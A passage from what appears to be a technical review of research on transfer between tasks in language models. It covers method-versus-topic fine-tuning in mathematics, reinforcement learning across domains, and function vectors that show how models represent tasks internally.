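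The models trained on both problem statements and worked solutions, but the researchers measured similarity only between the statements and did not control for similarity between the solutions. Solutions that use the same method may also share phrases ("count the pairs in two ways"), a typical length and an order of steps. A model could learn these writing patterns and do better on the target without learning the method in any general sense.

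The way the researchers made the problems could add to this advantage. One model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote each problem for a specified topic and method. It solved each problem eight times without being told which method to use, and the researchers kept the problem only if three other models agreed that the solutions used the intended method. This filter makes the labels more reliable, but it removes problems that people might reasonably solve in several ways. The advantage could be smaller in an ordinary textbook, where many problems allow more than one method.

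Some methods may also come with a recognisable kind of question. Pigeonhole problems often ask for the smallest number that guarantees something, and the answer is often one more than a simple product. In the second design, same-method training had an average advantage of 24.7 points on pigeonhole targets and 3.7 on complement targets. A shared pattern of question and answer could explain this difference, but pigeonhole solutions could also be better training material in general, which would raise the first figure and lower the second by the same amount.

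Comparing the wording of solutions wouldn't reliably show whether they use the same method. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether pairs of correct solutions to the same problem used the same approach. On standard measures of wording and meaning, two solutions with the same approach were sometimes further apart than two with different approaches. Much of the text in a solution restates the problem or sets it up, whichever approach follows, and rewording a solution could create more distance on these measures than changing the approach did.

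*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to take the alternative seriously. Li, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on long worked solutions and found that its performance depended heavily on the structure of the solutions and little on the content of individual steps. Even training on incorrect solutions did little harm. By structure they mean features such as checking and backtracking, not methods such as double counting, so their result doesn't contradict Goudarzi and colleagues. But it shows that a model can benefit from the form of a solution without learning correct mathematics.

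A better test would train two copies of a model on the same problems, but give each copy solutions that use a different method. The problem statements would then be identical, and the researchers could vary the wording of the solutions so that neither method has its own style. Lee and colleagues have already collected 469 suitable problems, each with at least three distinct correct approaches.

An older experiment suggests that the effect depends on worked solutions, whatever the models learn from them. In *Learning Beyond Pattern Matching?*, Guo, Didolkar and colleagues (2024) combined four arithmetic operations with four ways of presenting a problem, such as a plain question or a short story. They fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters on problems that shared either an operation or a presentation with the test. Sharing the operation had no clear advantage. The example answers in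 the paper are just numbers, so a model trained on "41 + 55" saw 96 but no method. There is less reason to expect a method to transfer if it never appears in the training text.

### Matched examples in a prompt

Models can also learn from solved examples in their prompts, without any change to their weights. Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, had GPT-4 name the skill that each of 7,500 competition problems required, then merge the roughly 5,000 names into 117 broader skills. For each test question, GPT-4 picked a skill and received solved examples of it. GPT-4 got 53.9% of the questions right, compared with 50.3% when the examples shared only the question's topic. Mixtral, a weaker open model, improved from 26.1% to 28.4% with the same skill labels.

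This is limited evidence that transfer follows method rather than topic, because the skills are mostly finer divisions of the topics. One of them is "understanding of triangles", which most people would call a topic. A skill-matched example therefore usually shares the topic too. The result shows that a closer match is better than a loose one, but unlike the two-by-two design, it doesn't separate topic from method.

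Guo and colleagues separated operation from presentation in prompts. Two of their three models did better when the examples shared the test question's operation than when they shared its presentation. After fine-tuning, neither kind of similarity had a clear advantage over the other in the same models, so a kind of similarity that matters in a prompt may not matter in training.

Matched examples don't always help, even in prompts. *AdaptMI* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the skill-matching method with five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and found little or no average gain. For the smallest Qwen model, skill-matched examples raised accuracy on difficult questions to 31%, from 22% with random examples, but lowered it on easy questions from 80% to 72%. Examples that look relevant can also mislead. In a case from *From Harm to Help* (2025), a model was given a solved problem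 about arranging the digits 1 to 8, then a new problem with the same digits. It copied the idea of splitting them into two groups with equal sums, although the new problem was about divisibility by 22 and needed a different idea.

The evidence from stronger models is mixed. Alshammari and colleagues found that a related problem in the prompt raised the score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale by up to 12%, but that is only about four problems on their 35-problem test. Rashid and Kellis gave 210 problems to the newer DeepSeek-v4-flash, which did about as well with a misleading example as with the matching problem and its solution. Almost all of its mistakes were answers that ran past the length limit. At least 97% of the answers it finished were correct, so no example could have raised that accuracy much. The fine-tuning effect may also be smaller in models that have already mastered all four methods,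 but nobody has repeated the experiment on a leading model of 2026.

### Structure outside mathematics

Yamauchi and Katsurai (2026), in *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers*, compared two kinds of similarity between languages. The task was to label each sentence of a scientific abstract as background, objective, method, result or conclusion. They trained four small models on one language at a time and tested them on eight others, which gave 72 ordered pairs of languages.

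Researchers measured how similarly two languages' abstracts were organised, using features such as how often each label appears and which labels tend to follow which. This structural similarity correlated with transfer in all four models, at 0.31 to 0.37. How closely the languages were related had no consistent correlation with transfer, although there was a weak one of 0.28 for one model, Gemma. For example, Chinese and Russian are very different languages, but abstracts in both almost never include background sentences, and transfer from Chinese to Russian was better than average.

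The structural correlation is modest, and part of it arises because some languages were better sources for every target. After the researchers controlled for how well a model did on its own training language, the correlation remained significant in only two of the four models. The 72 pairs also involve only nine languages, so they provide less evidence than 72 independent results would.

"Structure" may also overstate what transferred. The most consistent measure was how often each label appears. The Russian abstracts never have the label "background", so a model trained on them is unlikely to use that label correctly in French. Class balance had a similar effect in the Flipkart reviews, where changing the share of positive reviews changed transfer without changing the task.

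Language relatedness also failed to predict transfer in much larger models. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, fine-tuned seven models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on reading questions in Arabic. After adjusting for lower starting scores in Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese, which are related to Arabic, they found that scores in those languages rose no more than scores in Japanese, Korean and French. GPT-OSS-120B improved by 33.5 points on average and by 33 in French, probably because it learned how to answer this kind of question. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, already scored 88% and gained only 2.3 points. However, Dymkiewicz and colleagues found better transfer between languages with similar grammar, so relatedness can sometimes help predict it.

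The closest parallel to the mathematics experiment is *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), the study in which harmful behaviour spread more by kind of task than by subject. The researchers also built an artificial language to control subject similarity and task similarity separately. Both kinds of similarity increased the spread, but task similarity increased it more. In the natural-language version, harmful behaviour spread especially strongly between advice and tutoring, which fits intuition, since both involve telling someone what to do.

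### Would people who sort by method predict better?

In all 40 comparisons in the mathematics experiment, a person would have picked the better training source by judging similarity by method and the worse one by judging it by topic. Physics experts sort problems more by method than novices do, so experts might predict transfer better, but none of these studies tested that. Models assigned the method labels in the mathematics experiment, and nobody asked people which problems seemed alike or which training would help.

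Experts' labels would probably do less well than perfect ones, because experts would have to work out how to solve a problem before they could sort it, and they might disagree. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the people who compared solutions all had degrees in engineering-related fields and could read both solutions, but two of them agreed only 80% of the time on whether the approach was the same. Some methods also overlap. Goudarzi and colleagues mention several techniques that could count as either invariant reasoning or double counting.

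Sorting problems by method is even harder outside mathematics, because other fields often have no agreed list of methods. A business owner can easily see that a client email and a meeting summary are about the same project. But one person might think the email mainly requires persuasion, and so expect practice on sales letters to help, while another might think it mainly requires getting the facts right, and expect more from practice on summaries.

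## Does reinforcement learning carry skill between domains in the same way?

Recent reasoning models owe much of their strength to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains them mostly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers can be checked automatically. Findings about fine-tuning may not apply to this method, because a fine-tuned model imitates existing solutions and can pick up their wording along with their method. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and the reward usually depends only on the final answer.

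Many of these studies use an algorithm called GRPO. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets an advantage of

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, nothing separates them and the model learns nothing from that problem. So GRPO with this reward teaches a model only through problems that it already solves some of the time.

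### Mathematics improves after almost any training

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. A base model has been through pretraining but has had little or no training in following instructions. The mathematics test was MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the science test was GPQA. The logic problems were about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, and the puzzles were of 36 other kinds. The gains in percentage points were:

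| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Scores on each test rose most after training in the same domain, as people would expect. When the training came from a different domain, the gain depended more on the test than on how similar the two domains were. Training on the other three domains added an average of 21 points in mathematics, 14 in science, 8 in logic and 3 in puzzles. Training on puzzles raised science scores twice as much as training on mathematics did, although most people would probably consider mathematics closer to science.

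Yang and colleagues suggest that the model saw a lot of mathematics in pretraining, so almost any reinforcement learning can activate that knowledge. But some of these gains probably don't come from better reasoning. Guessing would score 25% on GPQA, yet the model started at about 10% and reached only 19.6% after mathematics training, so it must often have failed to give an answer that the marking program could read.

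The same problem affects the mathematics scores. The model started at 36% to 42% on MATH500 in this study, but *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.6% for the same base model. Yang and colleagues logged their scores during training. In a separate evaluation, the mathematics-trained model scored 82.8%. Measured from 71.6%, that is a gain of about 11 points instead of 26, though the two studies' test conditions may differ.

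Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar pattern with six domains and two larger base models, Qwen2.5 7B and 32B. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training on other domains, but to improve at logic, predicting a program's output, and answering questions about tables, they mostly needed training data from the same domain. The researchers tried to rule out formatting as the explanation by training until scores levelled off and by checking that the 32B model, which follows instructions better, showed the same pattern.

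They also attribute the pattern to pretraining, but difficulty could explain part of it. Within mathematics and programming, easier tests gained more from other domains than harder ones did, and the tests with the lowest starting scores gained almost nothing. Mathematics is also not always an easy target. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that it was the best source but the hardest target, and that training on other domains left it unchanged or slightly worse. That study compared guaranteed minimum accuracies, not test scores, which may account for some of the disagreement.

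### Does mathematics training help or harm programming?

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics: the base model and an "instruct" model that had already learned to follow instructions. They trained each version on 10,000 competition-style problems, 10,000 problems from Countdown (a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic), or both, which produced six models. All six improved on puzzles but got lower average scores across two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP.

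Yin and colleagues got quite different results when they trained three models on 5,000 competition problems. These are the scores before and after training on competition problems in both studies:

| Study | Starting model | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B base | 70.1 → 82.0 | 64.8 → 39.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B instruct | 82.9 → 78.0 | 62.8 → 53.6 |
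| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3 4B base | 58.5 → 82.9 | 44.1 → 61.1 |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3 8B base | 32.9 → 87.2 | 43.1 → 65.7 |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B instruct | 54.9 → 56.7 | 51.4 → 56.6 |

After training, Li and colleagues' base model scored 12 points higher on HumanEval and 26 points lower on MBPP, though both tests ask for short Python programs. They suggest that mathematics and programming need different reasoning, but that can't explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions. They gave the model three worked examples before each MBPP problem and none before the HumanEval problems, so the training may have changed how the model responded to the prompt. They also found that scores fell severely when the prompt template used in testing differed from the one used in training.

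The starting checkpoint explains much of the rest. After mathematics training, all three base models scored much higher on HumanEval, while the two instruct models changed little or got worse. The gain brought the Qwen2.5 base model to about the score its instruct version had before mathematics training. Mathematics training may therefore have given the base model some of what the instruct model had already gained from instruction training. Code training lowered the base model's MATH500 score from 56.4% to 50.8% but raised the instruct model's from 69% to 72%. Li and colleagues found that the code-trained base model often formatted its answers to other problems in ways the marking program couldn't read.

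Transfer also depends on how long the model trains. The HumanEval score of Yin and colleagues' 4B model fell from 58.5% to 7.3% after one pass through the mathematics problems, then rose to 81.1% after five. A researcher who stopped after the first pass would have concluded that mathematics training destroys programming ability. Longer training can also do harm, depending on the problems. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on either a mixed set of mathematics problems or a mostly hard set. The model's best HumanEval score was 82.3% with the mixed set and 73.1% with the hard set, where the score collapsed after about 100 updates.

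Yin and colleagues' most surprising result is that the subject of the training seemed to matter little. They also trained the 4B model on questions from the web, mostly in science and engineering, and on open-ended chat requests. Chat requests have no answer key, so another model trained on human preferences scored each response. The model's HumanEval score rose by 24.4 points after training on mathematics, 25.7 after web questions and 23.8 after chat, even though the mathematics and web sets contained almost no programming.

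Transfer from mathematics to chat was much weaker than from chat to mathematics. Yin and colleagues measured chat skill by how often a judging model preferred a response to one from GPT-4 Turbo, after adjusting for length. Training on chat raised this rate from 4.3% to 61.2%, while training on mathematics raised it to only 29.9%. Yet the chat-trained model scored 79.2% on MATH500, almost as high as the mathematics-trained model's 79.8%. Extra mathematics training is therefore less useful for writing client emails than extra chat training is for doing sums, at least with models like this one.

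### Training on games and puzzles

Games can train a model on problems that look nothing like the target. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 game tasks, in which the model sees a grid of text symbols and chooses moves, and tested it on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked reasoning tasks. The game-trained model got 63.5% right. Copies trained on 100 mathematics or 100 programming problems got 62.3% and 59.0% respectively, and the original model got 56.0%.

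So a model can get better at direct questions by playing games, but the evidence that games are better training than mathematics is weak. The game-trained model led the mathematics-trained one by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.0 that accounts for the choice of test problems but not for random variation between training runs. Reasoning Gym also includes games, and the game-trained model led in that category, though it led in algebra too. The changes were inconclusive on MathArena, a set of recent competition problems, and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software.

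Games can also teach models things that are useless elsewhere, such as that a king beats a queen, an example from *Stratagem* (2026). Its training method rewards reasoning that seems abstract enough to apply outside the game, and the paper reports gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming.

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo3, on four kinds of logic puzzle and no mathematics. They tested it on 100 very hard mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. The model solved 16 problems before training and 23 after fine-tuning on a stronger model's puzzle solutions. Reinforcement learning on puzzles then raised the total to 29, or to 36 with an added reward for correct solutions to which the earlier model assigned low probability.

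They also classified each step in the model's mathematical reasoning. Fine-tuning on puzzles had introduced steps such as trying out a hypothesis, backtracking after a mistake and checking a result. Ordinary reinforcement learning then nearly doubled the number of calculation steps and increased checking, but cut hypotheses by 70% and backtracking by 80%. With the added reward, the model kept more of both. This is good evidence that puzzles and mathematics share habits of reasoning. However, the model learned these habits through fine-tuning on another model's solutions, and reinforcement learning mostly changed how often it used them.

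### What could the training have changed?

Training in one domain might improve performance in another by teaching a skill that both need. It might also bring out an ability that the model already had but rarely used, or just teach it to format answers correctly. Or the training set might accidentally include material from the other domain.

Yin and colleagues tested whether better formatting explained the 4B model's gains on MATH500 by checking whether its wrong answers contained correct reasoning. Before training, 1.8% of its answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format, and 26.6% had faulty reasoning. After each of four kinds of training, format errors fell to between 0.4% and 0.8%, and reasoning errors to between 19.6% and 21.6%. Better formatting therefore explains little of the gain in mathematics.

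They didn't repeat this analysis for programming, where formatting may matter much more. Before training, the 8B model scored lower on HumanEval than the 4B model, which is odd if the test measures only programming ability. On MBPP, the 8B model often wrote line breaks as literal characters, so its programs wouldn't run. Converting these to real line breaks raised its score from 9.8% to 43.1% without any training. The scores in the table already include this correction, but other formatting errors could remain. Formatting also affected mathematics scores in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), where the base model scored 13% on MATH500, largely because it didn't follow the answer template. Fine-tuning taught it the template and raised the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning added another 10 points.

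Domains with different labels can still share subject matter. About 24% of the chat requests were about technology and computing, so the chat-trained model may have practised some programming. But only 4.4% were about mathematics or statistics, and training on about 1,000 chat requests still raised MATH500 from 71.6% to 76.4% and HumanEval to 83.5%. A few dozen mathematics requests are unlikely to have taught the model much new mathematics, and more probably helped it use knowledge it already had.

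### New ability or old ability?

To see whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of solving the problem within k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Training can raise a model's average success rate with one attempt per problem (pass@1) while lowering it with many attempts. Suppose training raises the chance of solving one problem in a single attempt from 50% to 90% but lowers it on another from 1% to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, both the original and trained models are almost certain to solve the first problem, but the chance of solving the second falls from 92% to 2.5%. Average pass@256 therefore falls from 96% to 51%.

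In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this reversal after training Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a school competition, pass@1 rose from 16% to 33%, but pass@1024 fell from 90% to 83%, a difference of only two problems. On BoxNet, a Reasoning Gym task that the model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 4% to 10% and pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%.

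The results also depend on model size and task. In the study by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, the 7B base model overtook its trained version on AIME at 64 attempts, but the 32B base model never did. On zebra puzzles, where the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues, training raised pass@k at both sizes. These puzzles are probably rarer in pretraining data than mathematics, so the base models had less existing ability for training to bring out.

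A fall in the total can also hide new successes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that training let the model solve some it had failed in 256 attempts, but made a larger number unsolvable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that the losses occur on problems where right answers are rare, because the model can settle on a wrong approach during training before it finds a right one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that models can gain new abilities if researchers find the problems with no successful attempts and make them learnable.

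Evidence from inside models is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 reasoning-related features that were inactive early in training but active by the end, and many others that training only strengthened.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines it as solving a problem that the base model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. But a language model normally gives every possible text some tiny probability, so in principle it could produce any answer given enough attempts. Researchers therefore have to choose a limit, and an ability that seems new when the base model gets 32 attempts may not seem new when it gets 1,024. Large limits are useless on multiple-choice tests, because sixteen random guesses at a four-option question include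 the right answer 99% of the time.

Even if all of these gains came from existing abilities, they would still matter to users, who normally see one answer rather than the best of 1,024.

### Same training, opposite effects

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruct model from Google, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved on MATH500, but on many other tests they moved in opposite directions:

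| Test | Qwen3 14B base | Gemma 3 12B instruct |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Science | 42.2 → 46.4 | 36.7 → 32.5 |
| Competitive programming | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| Tool use | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

No single similarity score for mathematics and planning could predict both a gain of 12 points and a loss of 4. The comparison can't separate the effect of model family from that of starting checkpoint, because only Qwen was a base model.

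Cheng, Huang and colleagues attribute such differences to the strategies a model uses. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 answers from Qwen before training with 16 after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the earlier 16, but 16 answers can easily miss a rare strategy. One that the original model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing.

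In their simplified theory, training keeps the strategies that work best across the training problems and removes the rest, without changing the relative probabilities of those that remain. Suppose a model facing a new problem would use strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. If training keeps only A and B, B's share rises to 30/80, or 37.5%, and C's falls to zero. The model then becomes more likely to solve a problem that needs B but can no longer solve one that needs C.

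The more the model's internal descriptions of two problems overlap, the more training on one changes its strategy on the other. But the overlap doesn't determine whether the change helps. If this is right, even a perfect measure of how similar two tasks are to a model would predict only the size of the effect. Predicting whether training on one task helps with the other would also require knowing which strategies each task needs.

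### Order, mixing and larger models

The order of training can matter as much as the choice of domains. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the science score was 38.3% after training on science alone, 25.4% after science and then mathematics, and 40.8% after mathematics and then science. Mixing mathematics, science and logic produced the best science and logic scores among the main strategies they compared, though one sequence did better in mathematics.

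Cheng, Hao and colleagues likewise found that mixing six domains did about as well as training on each separately. Developers of more recent models report more trouble. According to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning on several domains at once didn't easily produce good results in all of them, so the developers trained a specialist for each domain and then trained one model to imitate the specialists. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar solution with five specialists. According to the report, averaging the specialists' weights or fine-tuning on one domain after another can cause a "see-saw effect", in which improving one domain makes another worse.

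This may affect larger models less. *MMVistaReason* (2026) compared two model sizes and found that mixed training helped the larger one (9 billion parameters) more, but still lowered some of its scores. The largest model in any of these transfer experiments has 32 billion parameters. The leading models of 2026 have also had extensive training after pretraining. In that respect they are closer to the instruct models, whose programming scores changed little or fell after mathematics training, than to the base models, which gained so much.

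## Do models represent tasks as people group them?

Researchers with access to a model's weights can compare its internal activity on two tasks. If the activity is similar, the model probably handles the tasks in similar ways, even if they look different to people. Outside researchers can't do this with private models, so the evidence here comes from open ones, the largest of which has 72 billion parameters and came out in 2024.

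### Extracting a function vector

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises that vector in a series of layers. Most layers contain many attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The last token's vector matters most here because the model uses it to predict the next token.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of heads carry information about which task a prompt calls for. Their method has four steps, shown here for the task of giving a word's opposite:

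1. They give the model prompts made of examples, such as "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", and record every head's output at the last token. Averaging over many prompts removes most of what is specific to particular words.
2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer show a pattern and the model gets fewer answers right.
3. While the model processes a shuffled prompt, they replace one head's output with its average from the first step and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. They repeat this for each head.
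4. They average these effects over many tasks, pick the heads with the largest effects, and add up those heads' average outputs on opposites. The sum is the function vector for opposites.

Todd and colleagues used only ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The same heads provide the function vector for every task, and only their outputs differ between tasks.

Each test prompt was a single word with no examples or instructions. Adding a function vector to the last token's vector about a third of the way through the layers raised GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, plurals and capital cities, from 5.5% to 57.5%. Llama 2 70B's accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. In sentences where the right answer was a synonym, GPT-J gave an opposite 53% of the time with the vector for opposites and 2% of the time without it.

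These figures include only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. A function vector triggers an ability that the model already has.

### Comparing tasks

The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is their cosine:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors' matching entries and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal). For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a cosine of 0. The vectors in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries.

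To test whether a model groups tasks as people do, researchers use representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, because a single cosine can't show this. They make one table of how similar the model's activity is on each pair of prompts, and another of how similar the two prompts are according to people or a set of labels. Then they compute the rank correlation between the two tables, counting each pair once.

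Suppose a model gets four prompts. Two ask for a word's opposite, and two ask for its category, such as "fruit" for "apple". In each pair, one prompt is open-ended and the other is multiple-choice.

| Pair of prompts | Similarity in the model | Same concept? | Same format? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites, open and categories, open | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| Opposites, choice and categories, choice | 0.88 | 0 | 1 |
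| Opposites, open and opposites, choice | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| Categories, open and categories, choice | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| Opposites, open and categories, choice | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposites, choice and categories, open | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

The model's similarities have a rank correlation of 0 with the concept labels and 0.83 with the format labels, the highest possible with so many ties. The model groups the prompts by format, whereas most people would probably group them by concept.

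The second table could instead contain people's ratings of how similar the tasks are. Nobody appears to have tried this for whole tasks, but several studies have done something similar for words and sentences. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) used questions about which of two words is more similar to a third, and measured how often the word people chose also had the higher cosine similarity in each layer of a model. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared how people and models judge sentences. GPT-4 matched people best, but models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

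In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) found that larger models generally matched people's similarity ratings slightly less well than smaller models did, using nine collections of rated sentence pairs. This may be because the researchers used only the last layer, and larger models may represent meaning more clearly in earlier layers.

None of these results can replace ratings of tasks, because similarly worded requests can be for different tasks. The studies of tasks therefore rely on labels that researchers chose, such as "opposites" or "part and whole".

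### The same concept in another format

Changing the format of a question can change a model's function vector more than changing what the question is about. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B and 70B questions about opposites, categories and translation. The questions were either open-ended, in one of two languages, or multiple-choice. For open-ended questions, the function vectors grouped by concept in both languages. The vectors for multiple-choice questions were similar to each other whatever the concept, and roughly orthogonal to those for open-ended questions.

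This makes sense because the method picks the heads that most affect the next token, which is a letter in a multiple-choice test and a new word in an open-ended one. A person taking both tests would probably see finding opposites as the task and the letter as only a way of replying.

Opiełka and colleagues then chose heads differently. They used representational similarity analysis to score each head by how well its activity matched the concept labels, and added up the outputs of the best three to make a "concept vector". Concept vectors for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between formats. Some agreement was inevitable because the researchers selected the heads for matching the labels, but the result shows that the models contain information about the concept that changes little with the format.

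In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) repeated the comparison with seven concepts and four models, including Qwen 2.5 72B. A concept's function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were again nearly orthogonal. The two methods' top 20 heads also had little overlap, with zero to four in common depending on the model.

They also tested how adding the vectors changes the model's output. They gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts that mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French, followed by the word "salty". Without an added vector, the model favoured a French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. They then added vectors for the opposites task, taken from three different formats. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

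| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | the start of two French words for "sweet" (+31 and +27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector from multiple-choice questions made the model start a multiple-choice answer, even though the prompt had no options. The concept vector raised the probability of the right English word in all three cases. However, concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors from the matching format, and did very little when the prompt contained no examples.

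So the same model can group tasks by concept in some attention heads and by format in others, and the heads that most affect its answers group by format. This may help explain why answer format mattered so much in the fine-tuning experiments, although none of these studies measured training transfer.

### A concept that people have and models may lack

Opiełka and colleagues (2025) also looked for a shared representation of "next". People can see that the day after Monday, the letter after b and the word after a star in a row of symbols are examples of the same idea. But no head's activity matched the labels "next" and "previous" with a score above 0.16, while the best score for concepts such as opposites was 0.75.

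Llama 3.1 70B could still do many of these tasks. It got 98% right when the items came from a familiar list, such as the days of the week, and 62% right when it had to find the item before or after a marker. But it did badly on puzzles that use "next" in an unfamiliar order. In one puzzle, the model had to work out what "ghi" becomes if "abc" becomes "abd". It got 35% of these puzzles right with the normal alphabet, 10% with a slightly reordered alphabet, and none with a heavily reordered one.

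We'd expect these failures from a model that has memorised several lists and has no general idea of "next". But the method detects only representations that differ in direction, and a model could store the idea in a more complicated way. Each puzzle also came with only one example, and the model got most of the puzzles wrong even with the normal alphabet.

### Heads that describe the task in words

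Other heads seem to respond to the task no matter how the prompt presents it. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) converted the outputs of attention heads into the words those outputs make most likely. For prompts about opposites, some heads produced words such as "opposite" and "reverse", which describe the task instead of answering the question.

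One study compared prompts that give an instruction with prompts that give only examples, using 17 simple tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an average of 73% of a task's descriptive heads appeared with both kinds of prompt. Similar tasks shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often had different ones.

This is some evidence that models group tasks as people do, but the search favoured that result. A head qualified only if, in at least 10% of prompts, at least one of its top ten words was on the researchers' list of words for the task. A head that groups tasks in a way people have no word for would not have qualified. The study doesn't contradict the finding about multiple-choice questions, because instructions and examples both led to open-ended answers.

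Two tasks can share a head and still have different representations. One head produced words about cities on questions about capitals and words about companies on questions about who makes a product. Yang and colleagues found that inserting outputs recorded on the capitals task improved the naming of capitals, but outputs recorded on a related task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't have the same effect.

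A model can also represent a task correctly and still fail at it. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the same set of opposites varied up to fourfold depending on how the prompt was worded. Prompts that led to right answers tended to activate the descriptive heads more strongly, and strengthening those heads' outputs corrected some of the failures. Opiełka and colleagues also found cases where the model answered wrongly despite having the right concept vector.

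### Does a low cosine mean that two tasks are different?

Two vectors can have low cosine similarity and still have the same effect. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, took function vectors from prompts with one wording of a task and applied them to prompts with another wording of the same task. The experiment tested 4,032 ordered pairs of wordings across 12 tasks, with eight wordings each, and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

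The cosine similarity between two wordings' vectors was a poor guide to how well one wording's vector would work on the other. Once the analysis accounted for which task was involved, cosine explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in accuracy. For tasks such as plurals and past tenses, vectors worked almost as well with a new wording as with the original. An earlier study found a correlation of −0.57 between cosine and success, but it covered only three tasks, and function vectors barely worked on two of them. With 12 tasks, Nadaf's correlations ranged from −0.20 to 0.13.

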